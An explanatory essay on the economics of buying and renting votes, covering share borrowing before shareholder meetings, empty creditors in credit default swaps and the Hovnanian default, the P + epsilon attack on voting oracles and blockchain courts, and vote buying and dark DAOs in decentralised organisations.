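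Christoffersen and colleagues infer that many lenders don't know how to vote and are happy for better-informed investors to do it. Shareholders who knew how they wanted to vote would presumably keep their votes or charge for them. Share borrowing rose more at companies whose shares had a wide gap between buying and selling prices, a common sign that some traders know more than others. In Britain, borrowing was lower when an advisory service had warned of a problem with executives' pay before the record date, which suggests that the warning gave shareholders the information they needed.

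Opposition to management was also higher when there was more borrowing. The paper concludes that vote trading may do more good than harm because it moves votes to people who know how to use them.

That conclusion is more convincing for ordinary votes than for a contested merger. A shareholder may give away a vote because it is very unlikely to decide the result, but someone who collects 10 percent of the votes may well decide it. The study had no data on how borrowers voted. Its estimated prices for votes during mergers were higher, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

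Later evidence suggests that votes do have a price when they matter. *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (2022) finds that share prices fall and trading surges when new buyers can no longer vote at the coming meeting, especially if the vote is controversial. This suggests that activists buy shares for their votes. *The Role of Institutional Investors in Voting* finds that institutions that lend shares sometimes recall them or restrict lending so that they can vote, and that management then tends to get less support.

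### Lenders who prefer a default

The buyer of a credit default swap (CDS) pays the seller a regular premium to insure a borrower's debt. If the borrower goes bankrupt or misses a payment, the seller usually pays the buyer the difference between the debt's face value and its value after the default. The buyer can insure more debt than they own, unlike someone insuring a house.

Suppose a lender owns $100 million of a company's bonds. A restructuring would leave them worth $80 million and wouldn't trigger the CDS. In a default, the bonds would be worth $40 million, and the CDS would pay 60 cents for each dollar of protection.

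| Protection | Lender's total in a default | Lender's total in a restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $80 million |
| $50 million | $70 million | $80 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| $300 million | $220 million | $80 million |

(The premiums don't affect the choice if the lender has already paid them.)

The lender's incentive margin is $40 million, the value it loses on the bonds by refusing to restructure. The CDS payout exceeds that loss once the lender has more than about $67 million of protection. With more than $100 million, the lender does better if the company defaults than if it repays the bonds in full.

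Hu and Black named such lenders "empty creditors". *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2010) shows that these lenders can also be useful. A borrower who could repay may pretend it can't and ask for a debt reduction. An uninsured lender often agrees, since bankruptcy would cost it even more. An insured lender can credibly refuse, so the borrower has less reason to pretend. Lenders who expect this will finance some sound projects they would otherwise turn down.

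Lenders tend to buy too much protection. Suppose a company really can't pay, and a deal that keeps it running would produce either $100 million or $40 million to share, while bankruptcy would leave nothing. Without a CDS, the lender and the company split the money equally. If the lender has a CDS that pays $40 million in bankruptcy, it can insist on at least that much, so it gets $50 million in the good case and $40 million in the bad one. The two sides reach a deal in both cases.

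With a CDS that pays $100 million, the lender takes everything in the good case. In the bad case, the company can't match the CDS payout and goes bankrupt. If the good case has a 60 percent chance, the bigger CDS raises the lender's expected profit from $46 million to $60 million. (A fair premium cancels out the expected CDS payout.) But it costs the company $30 million on average, so together they lose $16 million. Charging a fair price for the CDS doesn't prevent this, because the lender profits from the threat of bankruptcy, not from the payout.

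Bolton and Oehmke find that the problem can be worse with several lenders. A lender who buys extra protection keeps the whole gain from tougher bargaining, while all the lenders share the loss if talks fail.

They also describe the near-collapse of the trucking company YRC. Some hedge funds were allegedly blocking a restructuring to collect on their CDS, and YRC reached a deal only after the Teamsters union threatened to protest outside the funds' offices.

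### Hovnanian's agreed default

A lender can also pay a borrower to default. GSO, part of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought $333 million of protection against a default by the homebuilder Hovnanian, according to BloombergQuint's *Canyon’s Friedman Laments GSO’s ‘Unseemly’ Hovnanian Swaps Deal* (2018). K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) explains how the two companies arranged a default that would do Hovnanian little harm.

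GSO offered Hovnanian financing on favourable terms. In return, Hovnanian had a subsidiary buy $26 million of its 8 percent notes and promised to default on the interest due to that subsidiary from 1 May 2018. Half a year's interest on those notes is $1.04 million, just above the $1 million that Kramer Levin's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events* gives as the threshold for triggering a standard CDS.

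Hovnanian also issued 22-year notes paying only 5 percent interest, which some observers expected to trade at half their face value. CDS payouts depend on the price of the cheapest eligible bond, so these notes could have raised GSO's payout to about $167 million. Manipulating a settlement price usually requires trading an asset, but this deal created a bond that would be cheap from the start.

Solus, a fund that had sold protection on Hovnanian, sued both companies. In January 2018 a judge refused to block the deal, and in May Hovnanian missed the payment. The parties settled on 30 May. Hovnanian cured the default the same day and kept the cheap financing. It maintained that it had acted properly and had not taken part in the CDS market.

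### How common empty creditors are

By 2019 the CFTC had counted 14 uses in two and a half years of what it called opportunistic strategies in the CDS market, according to vLex's *CFTC Scrutiny Of Opportunistic CDS Strategies Extends Beyond Manufactured Credit Events*. The count is more likely to include arranged defaults like Hovnanian's than cases where lenders quietly refused to compromise.

Researchers disagree about whether those lenders cause many bankruptcies. *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps* examines American companies from 2007 to mid-2011 and finds no evidence that access to credit insurance makes companies more likely to go bankrupt instead of negotiating a restructuring. It also finds that debt recovered more of its value after a restructuring when a company was more likely to have empty creditors, which fits Bolton and Oehmke's prediction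 that insured lenders bargain harder.

*Shareholder Bargaining Power and the Emergence of Empty Creditors* (Colonnello, Efing and Zucchi, 2016) finds that the risk depends on how strong a company's shareholders are. Investors buy more CDS protection on companies with strong shareholders, where lenders would otherwise have little bargaining power. The paper finds that this lowers company value.

Both findings can be true, because harm in one group of companies may not show up in an average across all of them. The 2007–2011 study also had to use indirect signs that a company's lenders were insured. The question is hard to settle because lenders generally don't have to reveal their CDS positions.

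### Changes to contracts and disclosure rules

Three CFTC divisions warned in the *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (CFTC, 2018) that arranged defaults might count as market manipulation. The heads of the CFTC, the SEC and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority then warned in the *Joint Statement on Opportunistic Strategies in the Credit Derivatives Market* (SEC, 2019) that such strategies could damage confidence in the market.

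The industry changed its contracts in 2019. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes the standard terms, published a supplement for new CDS contracts in July and a way to amend existing ones in August (Simmons & Simmons, *ISDA publishes Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Protocol*). Under the new terms, a missed payment triggers a CDS only if it results from, or leads to, a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition (Mondaq, *ISDA Launches The NTCE Protocol*).

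This should exclude a healthy company that skips a payment to its own subsidiary, but it doesn't address the lender with $300 million of protection, whose borrower really is in trouble.

Hu and Black suggested in 2008 that creditors might need a positive economic interest in a company to vote in its bankruptcy. Bolton and Oehmke argue that taking votes away from all insured creditors would go too far, because it would also remove pressure on borrowers to repay when they can. They prefer disclosure, which could let a borrower and lender agree in advance on how much protection the lender may buy.

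The SEC proposed a rule of this kind, 10B-1, in a release published in February 2022. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* describes it as a filing requirement for holders of large positions in security-based swaps, which include CDSs on a single company. The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025 and would have to restart the rulemaking process to try again (Mikkelson and Occhipinto, 2025, *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisors, Funds and Broker-Dealers*). A borrower can still ask for disclosure in the loan contract, but would have no public record of the lender's CDS positions to check the answer against.

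## Conditional payments that change behaviour and are never paid

GSO had to give Hovnanian cheap financing in exchange for a default. But an outsider can sometimes change people's behaviour without paying anything, by promising payments that fall due only if the outsider's plan fails.

### The price of an outcome

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outsider who wants the players in a game to act in a particular way. The outsider can promise each player a non-negative payment that depends on what everyone does, but can't change the rules or forbid any action. The paper assumes only that players avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action is never worse and sometimes better. An outcome has a *k*-implementation if some set of promises makes every other action dominated and costs the outsider at most *k* when the players choose that outcome.

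In an example from the paper, two people, here called Fay and Gus, each choose between a fast server and a slow one. Having a server to yourself gives a payoff of 6 if it is the fast one and 4 if it is the slow one. If both choose the same server, they split the payoff equally, so each gets 3 on the fast server or 2 on the slow one.

Suppose the outsider wants Fay on the fast server and Gus on the slow one. The outsider promises Fay 10 if both end up on the fast server, and Gus 10 if both end up on the slow one. If Gus picks the fast server, Fay now gets 13 from joining him and 4 from the slow one. If Gus picks the slow server, she gets 6 from the fast one and 2 from joining him. The fast server is therefore dominant for her, and by the same reasoning the slow server is dominant for Gus. They end up on different servers, so the outsider owes nothing.

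The paper's first theorem gives the price of any outcome *z* in a game with a finite number of actions:

*k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]*

Here *zᵢ* is the action that the outsider wants from player *i*, *z₋ᵢ* is what they want from everyone else, and *Uᵢ* is the player's payoff in the original game. Each term is the most that one player could gain by departing from *z* while the others stick to it. (It can't be negative, because *x* can be *zᵢ* itself.)

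The outsider should pay player *i* only for playing *zᵢ*, because paying her for any other action makes *zᵢ* less attractive. If everyone else follows *z*, the payment must be at least the most she could gain by departing from *zᵢ*. If anyone else departs from *z*, the outsider can promise her whatever it takes to make *zᵢ* her best action. These larger promises cost the outsider nothing when everyone follows *z*, because they only fall due if someone departs from it.

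| Outcome the outsider wants | Fay's best gain from departing | Gus's best gain from departing | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay on fast, Gus on slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both on fast | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both on slow | 4 | 4 | 8 |

An outsider can induce an outcome for free exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing strategy alone. This includes equilibria that the designer hoped would never occur.

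### The P + epsilon attack

One kind of oracle asks people to vote on a question, such as whether a freelancer finished a job, and rewards those who agree with the majority. A voter who expects the others to tell the truth does best by telling the truth too. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a method, which he credits to Andrew Miller, for corrupting such a vote.

Suppose there are nine voters, and each earns *P* = 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The true answer is "no". An attacker promises *P* + *ε* = 11 to everyone who votes "yes" if "no" wins, and nothing if "yes" wins. One voter's payoffs are:

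| Number of the other eight who vote "yes" | Vote "no" | Vote "yes", no promise | Vote "yes", with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle row, the voter's choice decides the outcome, so either way she earns 10 from the oracle and nothing from the attacker. In the other rows, "yes" now pays more. Voting "yes" is therefore dominant, and if everyone does so, the attacker pays nothing. The most the attacker could owe is 44, if four people vote "yes" and lose.

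This is a case of Monderer and Tennenholtz's result, first presented in 2003. A unanimous false "yes" was already a Nash equilibrium, since a lone dissenter would lose 10. The attacker's price depends on what voters would gain by departing from that unanimous lie, which is nothing. The designer can truthfully point out that a lone liar also loses 10 when everyone else is honest, but this doesn't change the attacker's price.

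The pivotal row also makes another Nash equilibrium possible. If five people vote "no" and four vote "yes", each "no" voter is pivotal and gains nothing by switching, while each "yes" voter gets 11 and would get 10 by switching. The attacker then loses the vote and pays the full 44. Woett raised this possibility in a comment on DanielVarga (2015), *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Buterin replied that confusion and mistakes would upset such a fine balance in any large group, and that he prefers to treat each voter's chance of being pivotal as zero. That is reasonable for thousands of voters, but less so for nine who can talk to each other. In DanielVarga's version of the game, every player also loses 1 if the attack succeeds, so a pivotal player does better by opposing the attacker, and helping is no longer dominant.

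### When honesty is strictly dominant

Now suppose that an inspector will later establish the truth and pay each voter 10 for a correct answer, whatever the others said. Voting "yes" then costs a voter 10, so to get a unanimous "yes", the attacker has to pay nine people at least 10 each, or 90 in total. A bare majority costs 50. The attacker has to make these payments when the attack succeeds, because the voters give up their rewards by voting "yes".

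This protection requires honesty to be strictly better than any alternative, but the usual definition of a dominant strategy allows ties. Truthful bidding is dominant in a second-price auction, yet there is also a Nash equilibrium in which Ana bids zero and her rival bids $200. An outsider could promise Ana a large sum if she bids zero and her rival bids anything other than $200, and promise the rival a large sum if the rival bids $200 and Ana bids anything other than zero. Both would then do best by complying, so the seller would get nothing for the painting and the outsider would pay nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove a related result for auctions that extend the second-price rule to several goods. An outsider can get bidders to act as if they care only about certain bundles of goods, at no cost and without knowing what the goods are worth to them.

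Strict dominance is hard to provide in a vote on facts. If an inspector could easily establish the truth, there would be little need for the vote.

### What the attacker needs

Voters must believe that the attacker will pay if the attack fails. Buterin suggests that the attacker could stake their reputation, use a trusted escrow provider or lock the money in an Ethereum contract that pays automatically. The contract has to hold enough for the worst case. If three losing "yes" voters had to split only 22 equally, each would get about 7, less than the 10 they gave up. The attacker therefore needs capital, even though a successful attack doesn't use it up.

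The attacker must also be able to see how people voted. Courts that run on blockchains often hide votes during voting. At Kleros, which resolves disputes by drawing jurors at random from people who have put down deposits, each juror first submits a scrambled version of their vote and reveals the vote later. This makes it harder for jurors to copy each other, but the attacker can wait for the reveal before paying. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a similar court for the Solana blockchain and points out that jurors can also prove their votes to a briber early, by disclosing the random number used to scramble them.

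An outsider who sees only people's actions can't always get them to act on private information. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, the outsider wants a player to choose "up" after one private signal, when it gives her 7 less than "down", and "down" after another, when it gives her 1 less than "up". The outsider would have to promise at least 7 more for "up" than for "down" and also at least 1 more for "down" than for "up", which is impossible. This is a bigger obstacle for a benefactor who wants honest answers than for an attacker who wants everyone to vote "yes".

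Some people may vote honestly whatever they are offered, or because they never hear about the offer. If five of the nine vote honestly, the attack fails and the attacker owes up to 44. An attacker who would gain 20 from a false answer still profits on average if the chance of failure is below about 31 percent, even if every failure costs the full 44. Buterin thinks altruism may help explain why Bitcoin has survived even though its miners are open to a similar attack.

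*Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach*, a 2024 survey, classes P + epsilon as a theoretical attack, but people have tried it on real jurors. Kleros ran a pilot in which jurors decided whether images showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu from a popular meme, and some attackers offered them P + epsilon bribes. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports "a fair amount of resistance". This is some evidence that jurors don't automatically vote for whichever option pays them most. But Kleros was assessing its own product, and a contest over dog pictures is weak evidence of how jurors would behave in a dispute over millions of dollars.

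### Larger deposits

One defence is to make voters put down a deposit and take it from those in the minority. Suppose each of the nine voters deposits 1,000. A person who votes "yes" and ends up in the minority now loses the deposit as well as the 10 reward, so the attacker has to promise 1,011 instead of 11. The most the attacker could owe rises from 44 to 4,044.

Buterin favours a version by Paul Sztorc in which voters in the minority lose more when the vote is closer, up to their whole deposit. He accepts that the attack still works and still costs nothing if it succeeds, but argues that the attacker would need so much capital that "perhaps we may simply be comfortable" assuming that no such attacker exists. That assumption is safer for small disputes than for an oracle that settles very large bets.

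Large deposits make the attack more expensive to start, but they also make it harder for honest voters to resist once they expect it to work. The rule penalises any voter who disagrees with the majority, so a voter who expects the attack to succeed also expects to lose 1,000 by voting honestly.

### Later rounds that judge earlier ones

A second defence is to let the next round of voting decide who is rewarded in the current one. Voters who took the attacker's side would then lose their rewards unless the attacker also corrupted the next round, the one after that and so on, which in theory would require unlimited capital.

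Buterin finds this fragile. Suppose that in one distant round the attacker really does pay *P* + *ε* to everyone who votes as required, whoever wins. Voters in the round before would expect that corrupt round to reward those who had helped the attacker, so they would help too, and so would voters in every earlier round. Corrupting thousands of rounds would therefore cost little more than corrupting one. The capital needed is also limited, because people care less about distant rewards. He estimates that it would be inversely proportional to the interest rate, and that a large enough deposit would give the same protection more simply.

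Working courts use a finite version of the same idea by allowing appeals. Each appeal at Kleros roughly doubles the number of jurors. In its policy for the highest court, Kleros tells jurors to look for evidence of bribes in the lower court, including P + epsilon attacks. In Schuh's design, panels grow from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and finally 31, and jurors in every round win or lose according to the final verdict.

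Schuh works through a $2,000 dispute between a client and a developer. Assuming the deposits are in dollars, each juror earns a fee of about $5 and loses $200 for voting against the final verdict. To keep a false verdict in place through every appeal, an attacker has to bribe at least 2, 4, 8 and 16 jurors in successive rounds. By Schuh's formula, bribing these 30 jurors costs at least $6,150, about three times the amount in dispute.

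That is the cost of ordinary bribes. A P + epsilon attacker would have to be able to pay roughly that much, but would owe nothing if the false verdict held. Schuh also argues that corrupting the final round would destroy the value of the token that jurors deposit, which the attacker must hold. This applies to an attacker who buys up most of the deposits, but a briber doesn't have to own any, and deposits in dollars would keep their value anyway. The final panel's verdict also can't be appealed. If jurors expect a promise to sway its 31 members, Buterin's objection applies and the earlier panels have reason to vote for the false verdict too.

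Appeals also depend on the loser bringing them. Schuh concedes that an attacker could pay the loser to let the deadline pass. Unlike with a P + epsilon promise, the attacker has to pay this bribe when it works, but it only needs to be slightly more than the loser expects to gain from appealing.

### Mixed voting

The nine voters could also exploit the attacker's promise by splitting their votes. If five vote "no" and four vote "yes", the true answer wins and the group collects 50 from the oracle and 44 from the attacker, which is 4 more than they would get by all voting the same way. Monderer and Tennenholtz warn that players who collude may be able to profit from an outsider's promises in this way.

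Strangers would find it hard to arrange an exact split. Buterin considers a plan in which each person votes for the truth with 60 percent probability and for the attacker with 40 percent. In a group of nine, this would accidentally give the attacker a majority about 27 percent of the time. Each voter would also be tempted to abandon the plan, because if the other eight stick to it, always voting "yes" earns 10.6 on average, compared with 8.3 for always voting "no".

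Buterin's objection applies to any such plan. If voting "yes" pays an individual more than voting "no", then always voting "yes" pays more than voting "yes" 40 or 49 percent of the time. He thought someone might eventually find a scheme that works, but that designers should prepare for the possibility that nobody will. A binding agreement among the voters would solve the problem, but voters who can make one can also agree to sell a false verdict.

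### Bidding wars between bribers

When an oracle settles a bet, one side wins what the other loses, so a briber may face a rival. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, analyses what happens when both make P + epsilon promises.

Suppose the attacker promises 30 to "yes" voters if "no" wins, and a rival promises 20 to "no" voters if "yes" wins. A unanimous "yes" is no longer an equilibrium, because a lone "no" voter would get 20 from the rival instead of 10 from the oracle. Everyone would rather be on the losing side, which pushes the vote towards an even split. Only the briber whose side loses has to pay, and with at most four voters to pay, the total is at most 120 for the attacker or 80 for the rival.

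The forum post suggests that voters will choose at random, favouring each answer in proportion to its bribe, which here would mean voting "yes" 60 percent of the time. But someone who collects a bribe gives up the oracle's reward of 10, so only the amount above 10 should count. Solving the nine-voter game on this basis gives an equilibrium in which each person votes "yes" about 56 percent of the time and "yes" wins about 64 percent of the time. The attacker has offered 50 percent more than the rival and still has a 36 percent chance of losing and having to pay.

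A rival who might make a counter-offer can deter an attacker without ever making one, especially if the attacker doesn't know how much money the rival has. This defence is weaker when the attacker is known to be much richer. It may also fail when a false answer slightly harms thousands of people, since none of them has much reason to fund a counter-offer.

A reader replying to the post cites the takeover fight in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* as a real case of two sides making competing promises of this kind to shareholders. The reader also describes a defence that doesn't need a rival. If the court allows appeals and the winning voters share a fixed total reward, some jurors can gain by forcing an appeal, in the hope that the attacker will run out of money and have to pay them.

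### When the players make the promises

Players can also promise payments to each other. Jackson and Wilkie (2005) show in *Endogenous games and mechanisms* that such promises sometimes fail to produce the best outcome for the group, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and binding promises cost nothing to make.

Suppose Hana and Ivan share a private road, and each can spend 6 on repairs. If only one does, the road is worth 5 more to each of them than it would be without repairs, and if both do, it is worth 9 more.

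| | Ivan repairs | Ivan doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hana repairs | 3 each | Hana −1, Ivan 5 |
| Hana doesn't | Hana 5, Ivan −1 | 0 each |

Hana and Ivan do best together if both repair the road, but each would rather leave it to the other. Under Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, an outsider could get both to do the repairs by paying 4 in total, because each would gain 2 by not doing them. Hana and Ivan could try to do without the outsider by each promising to pay the other 2 for doing repairs. If both did the repairs, the two payments would cancel out and leave them with 3 each.

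Hana can do better with a different promise. She offers Ivan slightly more than 1 if he does repairs and she doesn't, and promises to return anything he pays her. His offer then gives her no reason to do repairs, and he does them alone because her payment makes it just worthwhile, which leaves her with almost 4. Ivan could do the same. Since the two have only 6 to share if both do repairs, at least one of them gets 3 or less and would prefer to change their promise. Therefore, no set of simultaneous promises can make joint repairs stable.

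*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that some efficient outcomes can survive when two players take turns making binding offers, but not when they make them simultaneously.

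## Buying votes

People who sell their vote on a harmful proposal suffer from the sale only if that vote is pivotal, so votes can be very cheap. Suppose Julia holds 0.01 percent of the tokens in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that manages shared money through votes on a blockchain, usually with one vote per token. The treasury contains $1 billion, and a buyer wants to pass a proposal that would give him all of it. Julia would lose $100,000. If her vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result, selling it costs her only $100 in expectation:

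*lowest price she should accept = her loss if the proposal passes × chance that her vote is pivotal*

If 10,000 people like Julia held all the tokens, the buyer could get a majority of the votes for about $500,000. Julia's sale costs the other holders nearly $1 million in expectation, but she has no financial reason to consider that loss.

The buyer can lower the price further by bribing more people than he needs. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* explains that bribing a supermajority makes each vote less likely to decide the outcome, so voters accept smaller bribes. Suppose a proposal would cost each of three committee members between $0 and $27,000, with every amount equally likely, and each member's loss is known only to that member. A buyer who bribes only two members has to offer each $27,000 to be sure of both votes, or $54,000 in total. A buyer who bribes all three can offer each slightly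 more than $8,000, or about $24,000 in total, because each member then expects the other two to sell and their own vote to change nothing.

Large holders charge more per token. Someone with 10 percent of the DAO's tokens might decide the outcome one time in three and would want at least $33 million, about 330 times as much per token as Julia. Delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, may be cheaper. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) point out that delegates often control many votes but lose little if the token's price collapses. Most delegates are publicly known, though, so they risk their reputations and possibly prosecution if they sell their votes.

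### Paying only for pivotal votes

Julia's price depends on her guess about how others will vote. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that a buyer who can reward pivotal votes differently doesn't have to rely on such guesses and can win at almost no cost. In an example from a draft of the same paper (Dal Bó, 2004), three neighbours vote on whether to sell a shared green space to a developer at a very low price. The sale would cost each neighbour $10,000. The developer promises each neighbour $1 for voting "yes", plus $10,000 if that vote is pivotal.

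| How the other two vote | Payoff from voting "no" | Payoff from voting "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Both "no" | $0 | $1 |
| One "yes", one "no" | $0 | $1 |
| Both "yes" | −$10,000 | −$9,999 |

Each voter is always $1 better off voting "yes", so all three do. No single vote is then pivotal, so the developer pays only $3 for a decision that costs the neighbours $30,000. As with the P + epsilon promise, the offer prevents the cases in which the large payments would be due.

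This works in committees of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. If the sale needed all three votes, each "yes" would be pivotal and the developer would have to pay about $30,000. After hearing the offers, the neighbours could also protect themselves by voting secretly on whether to switch to unanimity. Each would do best to support the switch, because it would stop the developer from getting the land for $3.

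Simpler bribes cost more. If the developer can pay only for "yes" votes in general, or only for a "yes" result, she must fully compensate two neighbours to be certain of winning, which costs about $20,000. She could spend less by gambling that each of them expects the others to sell.

### Two competing buyers

Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying*, found that the price of votes can stay close to zero even when two parties compete to buy them. In their model, the parties take turns raising their offers, and each knows how much winning is worth to the other.

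In one of their examples, scaled up here to thousands of dollars, party X values winning at $2,200 and party Y at $4,200. Offers rise in steps of $1,000. The first of three voters prefers X by $3,100, the second prefers X by $2,100 and the third prefers Y by $5,100.

If the parties pay for votes up front, Y offers $1,000 a vote, buys two votes and wins. X doesn't respond, because Y would outbid it and X would still have to pay for a vote it had bought. If offers could rise in smaller steps, Y would win for almost nothing. The voters' own preferences don't affect the result.

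If the parties can make only campaign promises, which bind only the winner, X wins by promising the second voter $2,000. Y would have to promise that voter at least $5,000 to win them back, which is more than victory is worth to Y. A party that expects to lose can still afford to make promises, so the winner often has to offer much more than it would pay to buy votes.

The low price of bought votes is consistent with some historical evidence. Dekel and colleagues cite work by Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison, who argued that vote buying was widespread in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot and that votes sold for small sums. The model assumes that voters ignore the chance that their own vote will decide the outcome, which is reasonable for large elections but not for the three voters in the example.

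### Secret ballots and receipts

*On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a 2018 post on the Hacking Distributed blog by Philip Daian and three colleagues, gives three reasons why markets for political votes usually fail. Buying votes is generally a crime, a secret ballot lets a voter take the money and vote the other way without the buyer finding out, and a voter who does comply can't be sure of getting paid.

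Ballot secrecy doesn't stop every kind of payment. A buyer can still reward people if the overall result goes his way, as the developer could for $20,000. He can also pay opposing voters to stay home, since election officials often record who voted.

Secret voting isn't best for every group, because it also prevents constituents from singling out and punishing legislators who take bribes. It can still make bribery more expensive, however. Suppose three legislators would each lose $10,000 if a bad bill passed, and constituents would make any legislator they saw vote for it lose another $4,000. With public votes, a buyer can bribe all three so that no single vote decides the outcome, and pay each only $4,000 for the punishment, or $12,000 in total. With secret votes, constituents can only punish all three when the bill passes, so the buyer has to pay two legislators $14,000 each, or $28,000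 in total.

Secrecy therefore raises the price of this bill from $12,000 to $28,000. Once the punishment exceeds $20,000, the price is the same whether votes are secret or public, but public voting lets constituents remove only the legislators who supported the bill. Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless the people holding representatives to account are both powerful and well informed.

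Postal voting weakens the secret ballot because a buyer can watch someone fill in the form or simply collect it. Online voting has the same problem, and it can also create digital evidence of how someone voted. Cryptographers have defined two properties that an electronic system might need:

- *Receipt-freeness* means that the system gives voters no proof of how they voted, even if they want one. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced the idea after noticing that earlier electronic schemes supplied such proof.
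- *Coercion resistance* is stronger. It means that a voter can appear to obey a buyer or a bully while still voting freely, even if that person demands the voter's login details or orders them not to vote. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson showed that receipt-freeness alone doesn't guarantee this.

Some online elections let people vote again and count only the last vote, so a buyer who watches someone vote can't be sure that vote will count unless he controls the voter's login until the polls close.

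### Renting a vote in secret

Most DAOs publish every vote, so a buyer can easily check whether a seller voted as agreed. A program on the blockchain can hold the bribe and release it automatically, so the seller doesn't have to trust the buyer either. Legal risk is often low, and Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) describe vote buying in DAOs as legal and coercion as easy.

Making DAO votes secret would help against vote buying, but it might not be enough. A blockchain user votes with a private key, a secret number that works like a signature. Juels and colleagues' coercion-resistant voting scheme relies on a trusted party, or a secure joint procedure, to create the voters' keys. Blockchain users normally create their own, so a vote seller can restrict how a key is used from the moment it is created.

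Daian and colleagues proposed that a "dark DAO" could buy votes using secure hardware, which can prove to an outsider which program it is running. A seller could prove that her key will vote only as the buyer wants, and the buyer could prove that he can't take her money and will pay her after the vote. The buyer doesn't need a receipt showing how she voted, because he temporarily controls her vote.

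Opponents have a chance to respond to public vote buying, but a dark DAO could conceal how many people had joined and how much it had promised to pay, possibly even from its creator. Suspicion alone could also do damage, because someone who expected to lose could set up a dark DAO for the other side and then expose it to make the result look corrupt.

In 2018, a dark DAO was only a proposal, and Daian and colleagues noted that the hardware maker might refuse to license it or that the hardware might have flaws. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built two working prototypes in *DAO Decentralization* (2023). They considered dark DAOs a realistic future danger but not a current one, because a few large holders decided most DAO votes. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active dark DAO in 2024, although a successful one would be hard to detect.

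Austgen and colleagues also proposed a way to measure this concentration. Counting accounts can be misleading, because one person may own several and different people may want the same things. Their measure, voting-bloc entropy, groups together people with similar interests. The version they use in their proofs is

*voting-bloc entropy = −log₂(share of tokens held by the largest bloc)*

If 10,000 holders own equal shares of the tokens and all have different interests, the score is about 13.3. If the owners of 60 percent of the tokens don't care about the votes, they count as one bloc and the score falls to about 0.7. Those owners would probably all sell their votes cheaply, so a buyer could control the result by making them the same small offer.

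Low turnout also gives power to people who own far less than half of the tokens. If only half of the tokens are used to vote, and smaller holders who vote support a proposal by two to one, large holders with just over 12.5 percent of all tokens can defeat it.

Austgen and colleagues prove that an outsider has to bribe more people when voting power in a DAO is less concentrated. They also argue that votes are cheaper when many small holders own them. So spreading tokens more widely protects a DAO mainly by making votes harder to collect, and a dark DAO would remove much of that difficulty. Cong, Rabetti and colleagues found in *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (2024) that large voters controlled 76.2 percent of the voting power in DAO decisions. Most buyers could therefore still approach a few large holders directly.

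Preferences are hard to observe, so *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of the measure that groups people by their past votes. Researchers can use this version to track real DAOs over time, but a group of bribed voters could look the same as a group of people who simply agree.

One proposed defence against key rental is a proof of complete knowledge, which *Liquefaction* (2024) describes as proof that one person knows the key directly and can use it without restriction. A buyer can rent a vote only if the owner can't override him. If the owner has to prove that she knows her key, the buyer can't rule out that she has kept a copy.

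This proof doesn't make votes secret. If the DAO publishes them, the buyer can wait to see how Julia votes and then pay her. The defence therefore works best in a system that also hides votes and lets people change them.

### Vote markets in the open

Some companies sell DAO votes publicly. LobbyFi, one of the best-known, pays token holders to delegate their votes to it, then sells those votes at a fixed price or by auction. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that in April 2025 a user paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes attached to 19.3 million tokens. The buyer used them to support Joseph Schiarizzi, a software developer, in an oversight committee election held by Arbitrum DAO, which governs a blockchain network built on top of Ethereum.

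The tokens were worth more than $6.5 million, so the buyer paid about 0.15 percent of their value for the votes. The purchase gave the buyer more votes than established delegates such as the trading firm Wintermute. According to blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025), the committee seat paid 66 ether. For a candidate who cared only about the pay and did not mind the work, buying the votes would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of winning by more than about 8 percentage points.

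The votes may not have changed the result. blocmates reported that they helped secure the seat, but a post in *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, argued that Schiarizzi would have finished in the top five anyway. The low price is only weak evidence that people would sell their votes on something more harmful. Electing a qualified person to a committee probably does token holders little harm, so they would have reason to sell cheaply even if they expected their votes to decide the result.

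In another sale, the firm blockful bought LobbyFi's votes in an election for Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the network. The purchase was a "stress test" of the DAO's security, and the firm wrote that it wanted to strengthen the DAO's defences. According to a reply to *Governance Security*, the forum post about the test, the price was 1.4 ether.

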